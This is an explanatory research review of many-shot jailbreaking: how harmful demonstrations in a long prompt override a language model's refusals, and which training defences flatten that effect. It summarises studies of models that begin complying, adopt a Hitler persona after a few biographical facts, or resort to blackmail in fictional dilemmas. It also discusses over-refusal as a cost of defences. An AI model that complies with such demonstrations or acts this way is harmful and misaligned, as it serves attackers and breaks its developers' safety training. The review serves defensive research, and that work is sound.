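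For safety refusals, we can also check whether the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning away a model's refusals hardly changes its harmfulness signal. Both readings therefore predict that the signal remains after demonstrations. If demonstrations made the model represent a harmful request as benign, as Chen and colleagues' map suggests at first sight, both readings would be wrong.

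If demonstrations return a model to an earlier state, its drift should stop there, however many more demonstrations follow. If they act as something like fine-tuning, the model could drift past that state and become more compliant than its base model ever was. Chen and colleagues' map stops at 16 demonstrations and doesn't include the base model, so it can't show which happens.

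## Where the two accounts predict different results

Recognition and learning also lead to different predictions about a model's replies, which researchers can test without looking inside it. The table below has two columns for recognition, because a model might ignore which answer goes with which request, or might use that pairing to choose among tasks it already knows. Each row describes one change to an attempt to override a trained refusal.

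| Change | Pair-blind recognition | Bayesian selection | Task learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | Little effect after the first few | Refusals end, then answers stop improving | Answers go on improving |
| Scrambled pairing | No effect | Refusals still end, but answers may get worse | Answers become guesses, and refusals last longer |
| Larger model | Little effect | Could go either way | Stronger override |
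| Behaviour absent from pretraining | No override | No override | Override possible |
| Ability erased | Refusals may end, but answers are guesses | Refusals may end, but answers are guesses | Answers improve with more demonstrations |

If the model recognizes the task without using how inputs are paired with labels, more demonstrations should add little, since accuracy with random labels hardly rose after the first few in Pan and colleagues' tests. Under Bayesian selection, enough demonstrations overcome even a strong tendency to refuse, and the answers are then as good as the model's existing ability allows. Under task learning, the answers should keep improving, because further pairs specify the rule more exactly.

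Shuffling the answers among the requests does not affect pair-blind recognition, which by definition ignores the pairing. In Bayesian selection, even a wrong answer is evidence against refusing, so the model should still stop refusing, but it may no longer be able to distinguish two tasks with the same kinds of answer. A model that has to learn the task from the pairs has no rule to learn from shuffled ones, so its answers should be close to guesses and its refusals should be harder to end.

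Model size should matter little for pair-blind recognition, because accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew. Under Bayesian selection, larger models' refusals could be either easier or harder to override. The larger of Arora and colleagues' small networks needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted, which would make larger models' refusals easier to override, but developers may also train those models more heavily. Task learning should get stronger with size, as it did with arbitrary labels.

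If pretraining never contained the behaviour, pair-blind recognition has no learned behaviour to retrieve, and Bayesian selection gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Task learning could still produce the behaviour if the demonstrations contain all the information needed. If later training erased the ability, either kind of recognition might stop the model from refusing, because the demonstrations still indicate that an answer comes next, but its answers would be guesses. Task learning could rebuild a rule from enough pairs.

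### When the ability is still there

*In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether demonstrations could undo safety training in several open models. The demonstrations overrode refusals in Starling-7B and Vicuna-7B but not in the Llama models. Harmful answers became more likely in the Llama models, but their probability plateaued, and Xhonneux and colleagues judged these models safe even with very many demonstrations. Vicuna was made by fine-tuning a Llama model, so the difference probably comes from the refusal training rather than pretraining.

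Pair-blind recognition roughly predicts an early plateau. Bayesian selection also predicts a plateau, but only once the model has almost settled on the demonstrated task, and by then it should be complying. If a model levels off while still refusing, the Bayesian account would need an additional assumption to explain it. Refusal training might have made harmful answers unlikely even within the task of complying, which would lower the compliance rate at which the model levels off. Or the evidence from successive demonstrations might shrink so fast that its total stays finite, in which case harmful answers could become much more likely and still remain rare.

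Xhonneux and colleagues note that other work from the same period did not find a plateau. The Llama family also does not seem to be generally resistant to demonstrations, since Llama 3.1 8B was susceptible to them in later experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Dai and Patel.

A refusal could also weaken for a reason that appears in none of the three columns. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines odd habits that models acquire from blocks of similar training data, such as Tülu 3's habit of rebutting users. Tülu 3 rebutted less often with any examples in its prompt than with none, even when the examples were rebuttals, which all three accounts predict would strengthen the habit. Ten examples of rebuttals weakened it more than a single example of a correct reply did. The model may have learned the habit only for questions with no text before them. If a model learned to refuse under the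 same condition, a long prompt might weaken its refusals whatever the prompt contained.

*LongSafety* (2025) tested the effect of content separately from length by giving four models the same requests with random words, irrelevant text or relevant text of equal length. All four models were least safe with relevant text, and about equally safe with random words and irrelevant text. Content therefore has an effect that length doesn't explain, although the differences were fairly small in the Llama 3.1 models. The added texts were not demonstrations, but the same control would be useful in tests of overrides, because adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt, and either change could raise compliance.

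### When the knowledge is missing

Recognition and learning are hard to tell apart when a model already has the ability in question. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, so that the models lacked this knowledge from the start. The stricter of their two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They tested the models' knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each possible answer separately, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer noticeably.

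O'Brien and colleagues then put 16 solved questions in the prompt before a new one. This barely helped the filtered models when they had to score each answer separately. Both accounts predict this, because the model has no stored answer and the solved questions do not supply one.

However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models could still find answers in a passage, a skill they had kept from the rest of their training, so the passage only had to supply a fact and not teach them a new task. The models had no refusal training, so these results show whether they could answer, not whether they would refuse.

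Facts and willingness multiply, as in the earlier formula for the model that refuses to label reviews. Take an invented model that refuses 99% of multiple-choice questions and has to guess among four options when it does answer. Suppose that demonstrations raise its answering rate to 90%, that a passage raises its accuracy to 90%, and that neither affects the other:

| Share of all questions answered correctly | No passage | Passage with the answer |
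|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.25% | 0.9% |
| Demonstrations | 22.5% | 81% |

The rise from 0.25% to 22.5% comes entirely from guessing, and the passage adds little until the model stops refusing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about what counts as having an ability. If a prompt includes a French–English dictionary, a correct translation is not evidence that the model already knew the words.

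Before these experiments, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that removing knowledge from a model cannot stop a prompt from putting it back. Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget something. Its ideal form, exact unlearning, leaves the model as if it had never seen the data. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model that has unlearned the concept of a tiger but still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other things, such as zebras. A prompt that defines a tiger as a big, striped cat therefore gives the model enough to reason about tigers. They did not test this argument with experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are close to the ideal case, and they could use the knowledge once the prompt supplied it.

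By contrast, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found that six unlearning methods in actual use all made models worse at answering questions about forgotten facts when the prompt contained the relevant fact. They tested the methods on two models that had learned facts about fictional authors. In Gemma 2B, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100% of its original level, and one method left the model answering with strings of meaningless syllables.

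Peng and colleagues avoided the damage by adding a term to the training objective that kept the model's answers close to its original ones whenever the prompt supplied the fact. With three of the methods, this raised the average score on such questions from 0.54 to 0.98 (out of 1) in Gemma 2B and from 0.62 to 0.97 in Qwen3 8B. Scores on questions without the supplied fact changed by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Recalling a fact and using one from the prompt are therefore separate abilities, and training can damage either.

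O'Brien and colleagues observed something similar with circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did poorly on the biology questions even when the passage contained the answer. Every defence the researchers tested failed when they combined fine-tuning on the subject with a passage.

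A model's failure to recall something is also weak evidence that training erased it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rewording questions to emphasise certain key words was enough on its own to recover some of the knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned. This worked about twice as well as drawing random samples of the model's answers. In those cases the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. A test of the table's last row would first have to establish that training had erased the ability.

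Removing a tendency from the training data seems harder than removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and then given safety training. Demonstrations could still override these models' refusals. This result would favour task learning if filtering had left no harmful behaviour for recognition to revive. However, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and not for tendencies such as complying with requests, which need no precise knowledge. Ordinary text is full of people answering questions, so a model could recognise "answer whatever the user asks" as a familiar task and apply it to a harmful request without having read a harmful example.

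### How far the effect spreads

Examples of one thing sometimes change a model's behaviour in other areas. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad code makes it misbehave on questions unrelated to code. If demonstrations work by recognition, they could have similarly broad effects, because a model that recognises a familiar character can draw on everything pretraining taught it about that character. If the model instead learns only the mapping in the demonstrations, its behaviour elsewhere should change much less.

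Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in a 2026 post on LessWrong, tested this without changing any weights. They filled a prompt with harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, written as first-person answers that never named him. After about six such facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions, as judged by another model, fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74. The share of answers in which the model took on the identity followed the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

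The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with up to 90 examples. All three data sets came from earlier research on broad effects of fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues suggest that demonstrations must point to a coherent character who is well represented in pretraining, and that cities and dishes do not. This supports recognition more than learning, because more examples did not help when the model had no familiar character to recognize.

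Another of their experiments is harder to explain by pair-blind recognition. They mixed the biographical facts with ordinary assistant answers and put a meaningless tag around the biographical ones. The model then took on the identity when a new question had the tag and mostly remained an assistant when it did not. Tagging the assistant answers instead reversed the effect. Only the tag's placement had changed, so the model must have used the pairing between the tag and the kind of answer. It may have learned this pairing from the prompt, or it may have recognised the prompt as a kind of text in which markers separate two speakers.

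The same researchers also used demonstrations to undo fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. The answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes through the fine-tuning data, but only 14% after five. That fits a prior that falls further with more training. But in models trained for only one or two passes, the first four to eight assistant answers made the Hitler identity more common. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format initially cued what the model had learned in fine-tuning, before the content of the answers had its effect. If so, the format and the content were evidence for different tasks.

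Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied the same method to 15 historical characters and examined the models' hidden states with truth probes, which are classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. With up to 32 facts in the prompt, the models spoke in character, but their internal representation of truth changed little. False claims that the character would have believed scored somewhat higher, though, than false claims the character would have rejected. Neutral facts, or facts shuffled together from several characters, did not produce this difference, so the facts apparently had to describe one recognisable person.

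These results are consistent with a model imitating a familiar character without changing its internal representation of what is true. But such a shallow change is not specific to demonstrations, since fine-tuning on a character's answers also had little effect on the probes. In Llama 3.3 70B, it moved the scores of false claims only 5% of the way from the typical false score to the typical true one, whereas emergent misalignment moved the scores of claims about historical atrocities 28% of the way.

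The effects of context and fine-tuning differed more clearly in a study of privacy. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that used people's files and emails without first asking permission. Nothing in the examples violated anyone's privacy, but the models became much worse at judging when sharing information was appropriate in unrelated situations. Their accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models. Fine-tuning on examples of an assistant that asked permission changed accuracy by less than 1.5%.

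When Goel and colleagues instead put 32, 64, 128 or 256 demonstrations of such proactive help in the prompt, they found no statistically significant effect on privacy. They conclude that changes to the weights cause the collapse. The null result counts against the idea that demonstrations act as a temporary round of fine-tuning, but Bayesian selection can explain it. An assistant that respects privacy and one that doesn't would both behave this way when using the files is appropriate, so the demonstrations are little evidence for either. However, 256 demonstrations are far fewer than 3,000 training examples, and Goel and colleagues do not report effect sizes, so the test could have missed a small effect.

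For refusals, the closest evidence on breadth comes from Dai and Patel, who tested whether demonstrations of answering harmless requests make a model more willing to answer harmful ones. If demonstrations only conveyed that the assistant answers, the total number would be all that mattered. They rejected this for all four models, since the share of harmful demonstrations also made a difference, although in GPT-OSS-20B the difference was small. They then fitted

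> log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ × ln(H + 1) + β₂ × ln(B + 1)

where H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of harmless ones. A positive β₂ means that harmless demonstrations weaken refusals.

In OLMo 3.1 32B, β₂ depended on the stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning it was 0.092, so going from no harmless demonstrations to 31 would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.4. After DPO it was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it stayed there after reinforcement learning. Before DPO, both harmless and harmful demonstrations apparently made the model more likely to comply in general, but afterwards only harmful ones had this effect. How far the effect of demonstrations spreads therefore depends partly on earlier training, not only on whether the model recognises or learns the task.

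### A refusal to sort numbers

Of the table's five rows, the number of demonstrations has the most direct evidence from refusals. The experiments with scrambled pairs, from Min and colleagues onwards, used classification and multiple-choice tasks. Dai and Patel changed the mix and order of their demonstrations but kept each answer paired with its own request. The clearest comparisons of model size also come from classification. For refusals, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of each developer's training. For example, GPT-OSS-20B resisted demonstrations that overrode refusals in both the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Gemma 4 31B.

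For behaviour absent from pretraining, the best evidence comes from small networks that fitted new mathematical functions, but those networks had no refusals to override. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text did refuse, but nobody can be sure what the filter removed. Studies of unlearning mostly put facts in the prompt instead of examples of a rule. The main missing experiment is therefore one that scrambles the pairing of inputs and outputs in examples of a refused task, using a model whose abilities the researchers know.

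A harmless version could use the number task of Confavreux and colleagues, in which a straight line divides pairs of whole numbers into two groups with invented names. Researchers would draw the line through the middle of the range at an angle of 30 degrees. They would fine-tune one copy of an open model, the taught model, to learn the rule, and then train it to refuse to sort such pairs. They would train a second copy, the untaught model, only to refuse.

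Greenblatt and colleagues' method is one way to check that the taught model keeps its ability. They fine-tuned models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Here the taught model would sort correctly with the password and refuse without it. Recovery would be complete if the model sorted as accurately without the password as with it.

Both models would then receive up to several hundred demonstrations without the password, with the group names either correct or scrambled. Prompts of the same length with unrelated questions and answers would show how much of any change comes from length alone. The researchers would record how often each model sorts at all and how often it is right when it does. They could also compare the probabilities of the two group names while the model is still refusing, since one can be more probable than the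 other even if both are unlikely.

The three accounts predict different accuracy in long prompts:

| Model and demonstrations | Pair-blind recognition | Bayesian selection | Task learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, correct names | As with the password | As with the password | As with the password |
| Taught, scrambled names | As with the password | High at first, then falling | Falling towards 50% |
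| Untaught, correct names | 50% | Up to about 89% | Can rise above 89% |

The closest familiar rule, asking which of the two numbers is larger, corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. In a square, lines through the centre at 30 and 45 degrees agree on about 89% of the area, so an untaught model that could only choose among familiar comparisons should stop improving at about 89%. A fairly small model can do the task if it does not refuse, since Llama 3 8B solved a 30-degree version.

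The refusals would be as informative as the accuracy. If the model stopped refusing equally fast with correct and scrambled names, it would not need a rule to do so, even if it later learned one. If it kept refusing for much longer with scrambled names, the rule would be helping to override the refusal, as the learning account predicts.

The researchers could use a third copy to fill in the row on erasure. They would teach it the rule and then fine-tune it on random group names until the password no longer improved its accuracy. To check that the rule was gone and not just suppressed, they could fine-tune a duplicate on a few correct examples. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden ability this way with a single example, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. If the duplicate relearned the rule no faster than the untaught model, the researchers could treat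 the ability as erased and test whether demonstrations alone would bring it back.

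## Training a model to resist examples

Developers who want a model to keep refusing in long prompts have four broad options. They can make the unwanted behaviour less likely from the start, weaken the effect of demonstrations of it, remove the ability behind it, or train the model to treat examples in a prompt as text written by someone else. How well each option works should depend on whether demonstrations override refusals through task recognition or task learning.

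### Four defences and their costs

Lowering the prior is the simplest option, since it only takes more of the usual refusal training. If the first few demonstrations have nearly all the effect, as under pair-blind recognition, a prior low enough to withstand five of them should also withstand five hundred. Under Bayesian selection, a lower prior only delays the override, as in the earlier worked examples. But a model trained harder to refuse may also decline harmless requests that look similar, or become worse at adapting to harmless examples.

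Reducing the influence of demonstrations would flatten the slope, which would help at any prompt length. But it is hard to do selectively. The heads that Gao and Gao traced copy arbitrary labels from a prompt, and if the model also uses them to follow harmful demonstrations, weakening them would make it worse at ordinary labelling tasks.

Overriding a model's refusals can't restore an ability the model lacks. Filtering the pretraining data can keep a model from learning precise facts, though a prompt may supply them again. Another approach is pruning, which deletes some of a finished model's weights. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares this effect in pruned and unpruned models. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.300 without pruning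 and 0.036 with it. Pruning helped less in Qwen2.5 32B, where the scores were 0.224 and 0.153. These results show some resistance to later fine-tuning, but demonstrations in a prompt could have a different effect.

Removal also takes knowledge away from people with a legitimate use for it. Anthropic has studied a compromise that confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules, which can be switched on or off.

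The fourth option is to teach the model to weigh examples by who wrote them. Chat models use markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and in training the text marked as the assistant's is usually the model's own. A list of harmful answers presented as earlier assistant replies is therefore misleading evidence about how this assistant behaves. A model could learn to refuse when it sees such a list.

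In Bayesian terms, this adds a third task to complying and refusing. Under the new task, which we can call recovering, the prompt contains bad examples but the model's own reply is a refusal. If the examples have the same probability P under complying and recovering, then after n of them

> odds of complying against recovering = (ρ_comply × Pⁿ) / (ρ_recover × Pⁿ) = ρ_comply / ρ_recover

The number of demonstrations cancels out, so if training makes recovering 99 times as probable as complying, the probability of complying can't rise above 1%, however long the prompt. The model still learns from the examples that this is not an ordinary conversation, so the training need not impair its in-context learning elsewhere. But the model has to distinguish harmful demonstrations from the many legitimate ones that users supply, and it might rely on superficial features of the prompts it saw in training.

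A developer can also put the recovery in the prompt, as Chen and colleagues did with their single refusal at the end. Training it into the weights would make the defence available to people who run a model on their own computers.

### Fine-tuning on recoveries

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuning all of its weights in a single pass through about 4,000 examples. Some of these were prompts in which an assistant repeatedly answered harmful questions (8 to 49 times) or insulted the user (8 to 65 times), followed by a proper reply to the last message. They trained the model to produce that final reply, but not the ones before it. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational ability and in-context learning.

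Half of the prompts with bad demonstrations used the standard markers to separate the turns. The other half used substitutes, to cover cases where the company running the model strips the standard markers from users' text, which is called input sanitisation.

The researchers then tested the model with up to 48 demonstrations before each of 100 final requests. The insults and one set of harmful requests were new examples from the same sources as the training data. Two other sets of harmful requests came from sources not used in training.

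They measured the negative log-likelihood of the bad reply per token, took its logarithm, and fitted a straight line as the number of demonstrations doubled. A negative slope means that the bad reply becomes more likely with each doubling. Two older language models also judged whether the model's actual replies to the longest prompts were appropriate. The table gives the results with standard markers, using the judgements of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

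| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Appropriate before | Appropriate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | steeper than −0.022 | −0.011 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | steeper than −0.003 | +0.010 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third source | steeper than −0.007 | +0.002 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | 4% | 100% |

With substitute markers, fine-tuning changed the slope on requests from the training source from −0.022 to −0.013, which is still clearly negative. On the other three sets, it flattened or reversed the slope, from −0.003 to +0.003, from −0.007 to +0.001, and from −0.013 to +0.005. Oddly, the weakest result came from the most familiar requests, and Ackerman and Panickssery don't explain why.

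Input sanitisation helped a lot even without fine-tuning. When the demonstrations had substitute markers, the original model answered at least 99% of the harmful requests appropriately, although it still insulted the user in more than half of the tests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model this small failed to follow the unfamiliar markers. A larger model might understand them and be easier to override, so sanitisation may work less well on larger models.

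The remaining negative slope implies that a long enough prompt could still succeed. They estimate that overrides would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Meta built Llama 3.1 to accept about 128,000 tokens, so a prompt of this length would fit. The estimate is also rough, because it assumes that overrides begin once the negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1.0. With sanitisation, the original model's value had already fallen below that, yet the model still answered 99% of those requests appropriately.

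### What the fine-tuning left intact

A model can resist every harmful demonstration by refusing everything, so Ackerman and Panickssery tested for excessive caution with 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and about as many of the harmful ones. Training on refusals had apparently made it better at distinguishing the two.

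The test of in-context learning gave the model up to 64 examples of a sequence of ones and zeros followed by a sequence of "evens" and "odds", with no instructions, so the model had to work out the rule from the examples. Fine-tuning hardly changed its performance. This is good evidence that the training did not damage in-context learning as a whole, but it is only one task, and the training data had included number sequences to prevent such damage. The model's ability to learn a user's writing style or an unusual labelling rule might have suffered more.

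Fine-tuning slightly changed how the model converses. Its score on MT-Bench, a standard test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But when judges compared replies side by side in long, ordinary conversations, they preferred the original model in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned one in about 20%. The fine-tuned model's replies contained fewer explanations and lists. The judges did prefer its refusals, which were less generic and offered more help. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the change in style.

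They had less success with activation steering. Their vectors, meant to mark text as the user's or the model's own, either had no useful effect or disrupted ordinary in-context processing along with the override. Adding the vectors to fine-tuning did not reliably improve on fine-tuning alone. The shared-heads argument predicts this disruption from a blunt intervention inside the network, and training on examples mostly avoided it.

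### Why the slope changed this time

Anil and colleagues had found that similar fine-tuning moved the intercept but not the slope. The two experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

The length of the training prompts seems especially important. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten demonstrations and tested with up to thirty. A model that had learned to recover after ten bad examples might not recognise the same situation after thirty. Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and tested with no more than 48, so they never tested their model on a longer list than it had been trained on. Their result shows that training can flatten the slope within the range it covers, but not that the slope stays flat beyond that range, which is what Anil and colleagues tested.

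Ackerman and Panickssery credit the substitute markers in their training data. They report that the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set without them. Varying the markers may have forced the model to respond to the demonstrations' content rather than to one particular format.

The models differed as well. Anil and colleagues used models from Anthropic's Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones learned faster from demonstrations, which would make their slopes harder to flatten. Ackerman and Panickssery think a sudden failure in longer prompts is unlikely, because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope as demonstrations increased into the hundreds. But those models had not received Ackerman and Panickssery's training, and a defence learned from prompts of limited length could fail in longer ones even if an undefended model shows nothing unusual there.

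### Whether the model still learns from the examples

A flat slope could mean that the model has stopped learning from harmful demonstrations, or that it has learned to recognise prompts full of them and refuse. The slope could also look flat because a very low prior hides the effect of demonstrations in short prompts. In the earlier two-task example with per-example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and a prior of 1 in a million, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated reply is 1.20 with no demonstrations and 1.19 with eight, but falls to 0.68 with twelve and 0.12 with sixteen.

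A low prior can't explain a slope that turns positive, though. On the second source of harmful requests, each doubling of the number of demonstrations made the bad reply less likely. The model must have been using the demonstrations in some way, and the natural explanation is that they had become evidence for refusing, as one would expect if the training had added something like the recovering task. The intact performance on the parity puzzles and the success with new sources also support this explanation.

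Another experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery also fits this account. They trained a version of the model to predict the bad replies in the demonstrations as well as its own proper reply at the end. In the Bayesian example, this would make the demonstrations more probable under recovering and so reduce the advantage of complying. The slopes became very flat, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour along with the distinction between those replies and its own.

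The evidence is weaker on the two sets where the slope is close to zero, since a low prior or weaker learning could produce the same result. A direct test would add a harmless feature to the harmful demonstrations, such as the neutral opening phrase that Dai and Patel used. If the fine-tuned model refused but copied the phrase, it would still be learning from the examples and only declining to follow their harmful part. If it refused without copying the phrase, the training would have weakened the influence of the whole prompt.

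### The cost to ordinary in-context learning

More general fine-tuning can make a model worse at following examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. It distinguished examples that draw out what a model already knows from examples that have to override its expectations, such as a person's earlier survey answers when the model must predict their next one.

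When examples had to override expectations, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. Instruction tuning therefore seems to largely preserve task recognition but often weaken the ability to adapt to something unexpected.

Accuracy understates the damage done by instruction tuning. When Gemma predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the negative log-likelihood of the right answer rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave that answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model chose almost as well but was far too confident. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that instruction tuning may create priors too strong for examples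 to overcome. Developers want a model to resist examples that encourage it to answer harmful requests, but the same resistance is a defect when a user is trying to show the model how they write.

The damage is avoidable. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on long series of examples from the same person or source, training them to predict each output from the ones before. The fine-tuned models had lower error than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons on held-out multiple-choice tasks. Models trained to follow examples this closely might also be easier to override, so a developer would have to combine this training with recoveries and test both.

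Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found a similar loss. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model towards one side of everyday disagreements about values, such as individual choice over the wishes of the group. The models became harder to steer to the other side, even with an explicit instruction. More training steps and a weaker penalty for departing from the original model both made this worse.

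The models could have lost either the willingness to give the other side's answer or the ability to tell which answer that was. To separate the two, the researchers described a point of view and asked the models which of two answers expressed it. In most cases where a model failed to follow an instruction, it also failed this question, so unwillingness alone explained only a small share of the failures. Training the models toward a default answer had also impaired their ability to recognize the alternative.

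When Dierking and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models only on matching answers to points of view, the models regained much of their lost steerability and mostly kept the trained default. A model can therefore have a strong default and still depart from it when asked. These experiments used instructions, and demonstrations might be more or less effective. For refusals, the results suggest that pushing a prior ever lower may damage related harmless abilities, but that developers can repair some of the damage.

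### Training on reasons as well as cases

Training on recoveries teaches a model what to do in particular situations. If the model learns only the surface features of those situations, an unfamiliar prompt could still override its refusals. Some developers therefore also train models on the reasons for refusing, in the hope that the reasons apply more widely.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version, which the company used for its o-series models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI began with a model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and collected answers whose reasoning referred to the rules. It then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model had to recall the rules. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with a reward model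 that had access to the rules.

OpenAI reported that o1 withstood attempts to get around its refusals better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. Conventional refusal training often improves one and worsens the other. OpenAI also reported good generalisation to unfamiliar safety scenarios. The announcement combines results for several kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how o1 responded as demonstrations accumulated. Reasoning might still help, because a model that reasons first can notice that a prompt is a list of bad examples before it begins its answer. The exception in Dai and Patel's tests, GPT-OSS-20B, is also an OpenAI reasoning model, but one model isn't enough to establish why it differed.

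*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared training on examples alone with training on examples that include reasons. In fictional dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, it did so in 22% of tests. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining in very similar dilemmas lowered this only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values and why it was declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

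Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the model never practised resisting temptation itself. About 3 million tokens of this data had the same effect as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely imitated the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

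It is less certain that the reasons themselves were responsible. When preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, but rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways besides adding reasons. Kim and Kim's earlier finding that training on the reasons for refusing reduced mistaken refusals gives some independent support to the view that the reasons mattered.

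Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original misbehaviour resembles task recognition. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, none of which concerned blackmail, lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. If this explanation is right, such training changes how the model predicts an AI will act in unfamiliar situations that refusal training doesn't cover. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could acquire different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

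The same approach could help against demonstrations by giving the model a firmer idea of how its own character behaves, whatever the prompt attributes to it. But a fictional dilemma gives the model a tempting opportunity, while a long prompt gives it evidence that the assistant has already given in many times. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure the cumulative effect of that evidence. They consider direct training sensible for narrow weaknesses, such as a particular way around refusals, so a developer would probably train on both recoveries and reasons.

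### Judging current models

Some of the improvement from training on reasons seems to have reached released models. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful conduct by AI agents, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasoning in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 directly on imitations of one such test and introduced the broader methods later. But the two models differ in many other ways, and behaving well in an agent's dilemma differs from resisting a hundred demonstrations.

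There is little direct evidence on whether training can make a model resist examples. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model, failed to resist demonstrations in Dai and Patel's experiments, and the two commercial models that did better in Chen and colleagues' tests are now old.

A single success rate isn't enough to judge a newer model. Two models might each give harmful answers to 5% of requests after 32 demonstrations, but after 256, one might still be at 5% and the other at 60%. Even a flat rate up to 256 is weak evidence of how a model will respond to the thousands of demonstrations that fit in a long context window. Evaluators would need to report rates at several lengths, including some longer than those used in training, and test harmless in-context learning at the same lengths. They would also need to say whether separate filters were screening the requests and answers, because a filter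 can lower the rate without changing how the model itself responds to examples.
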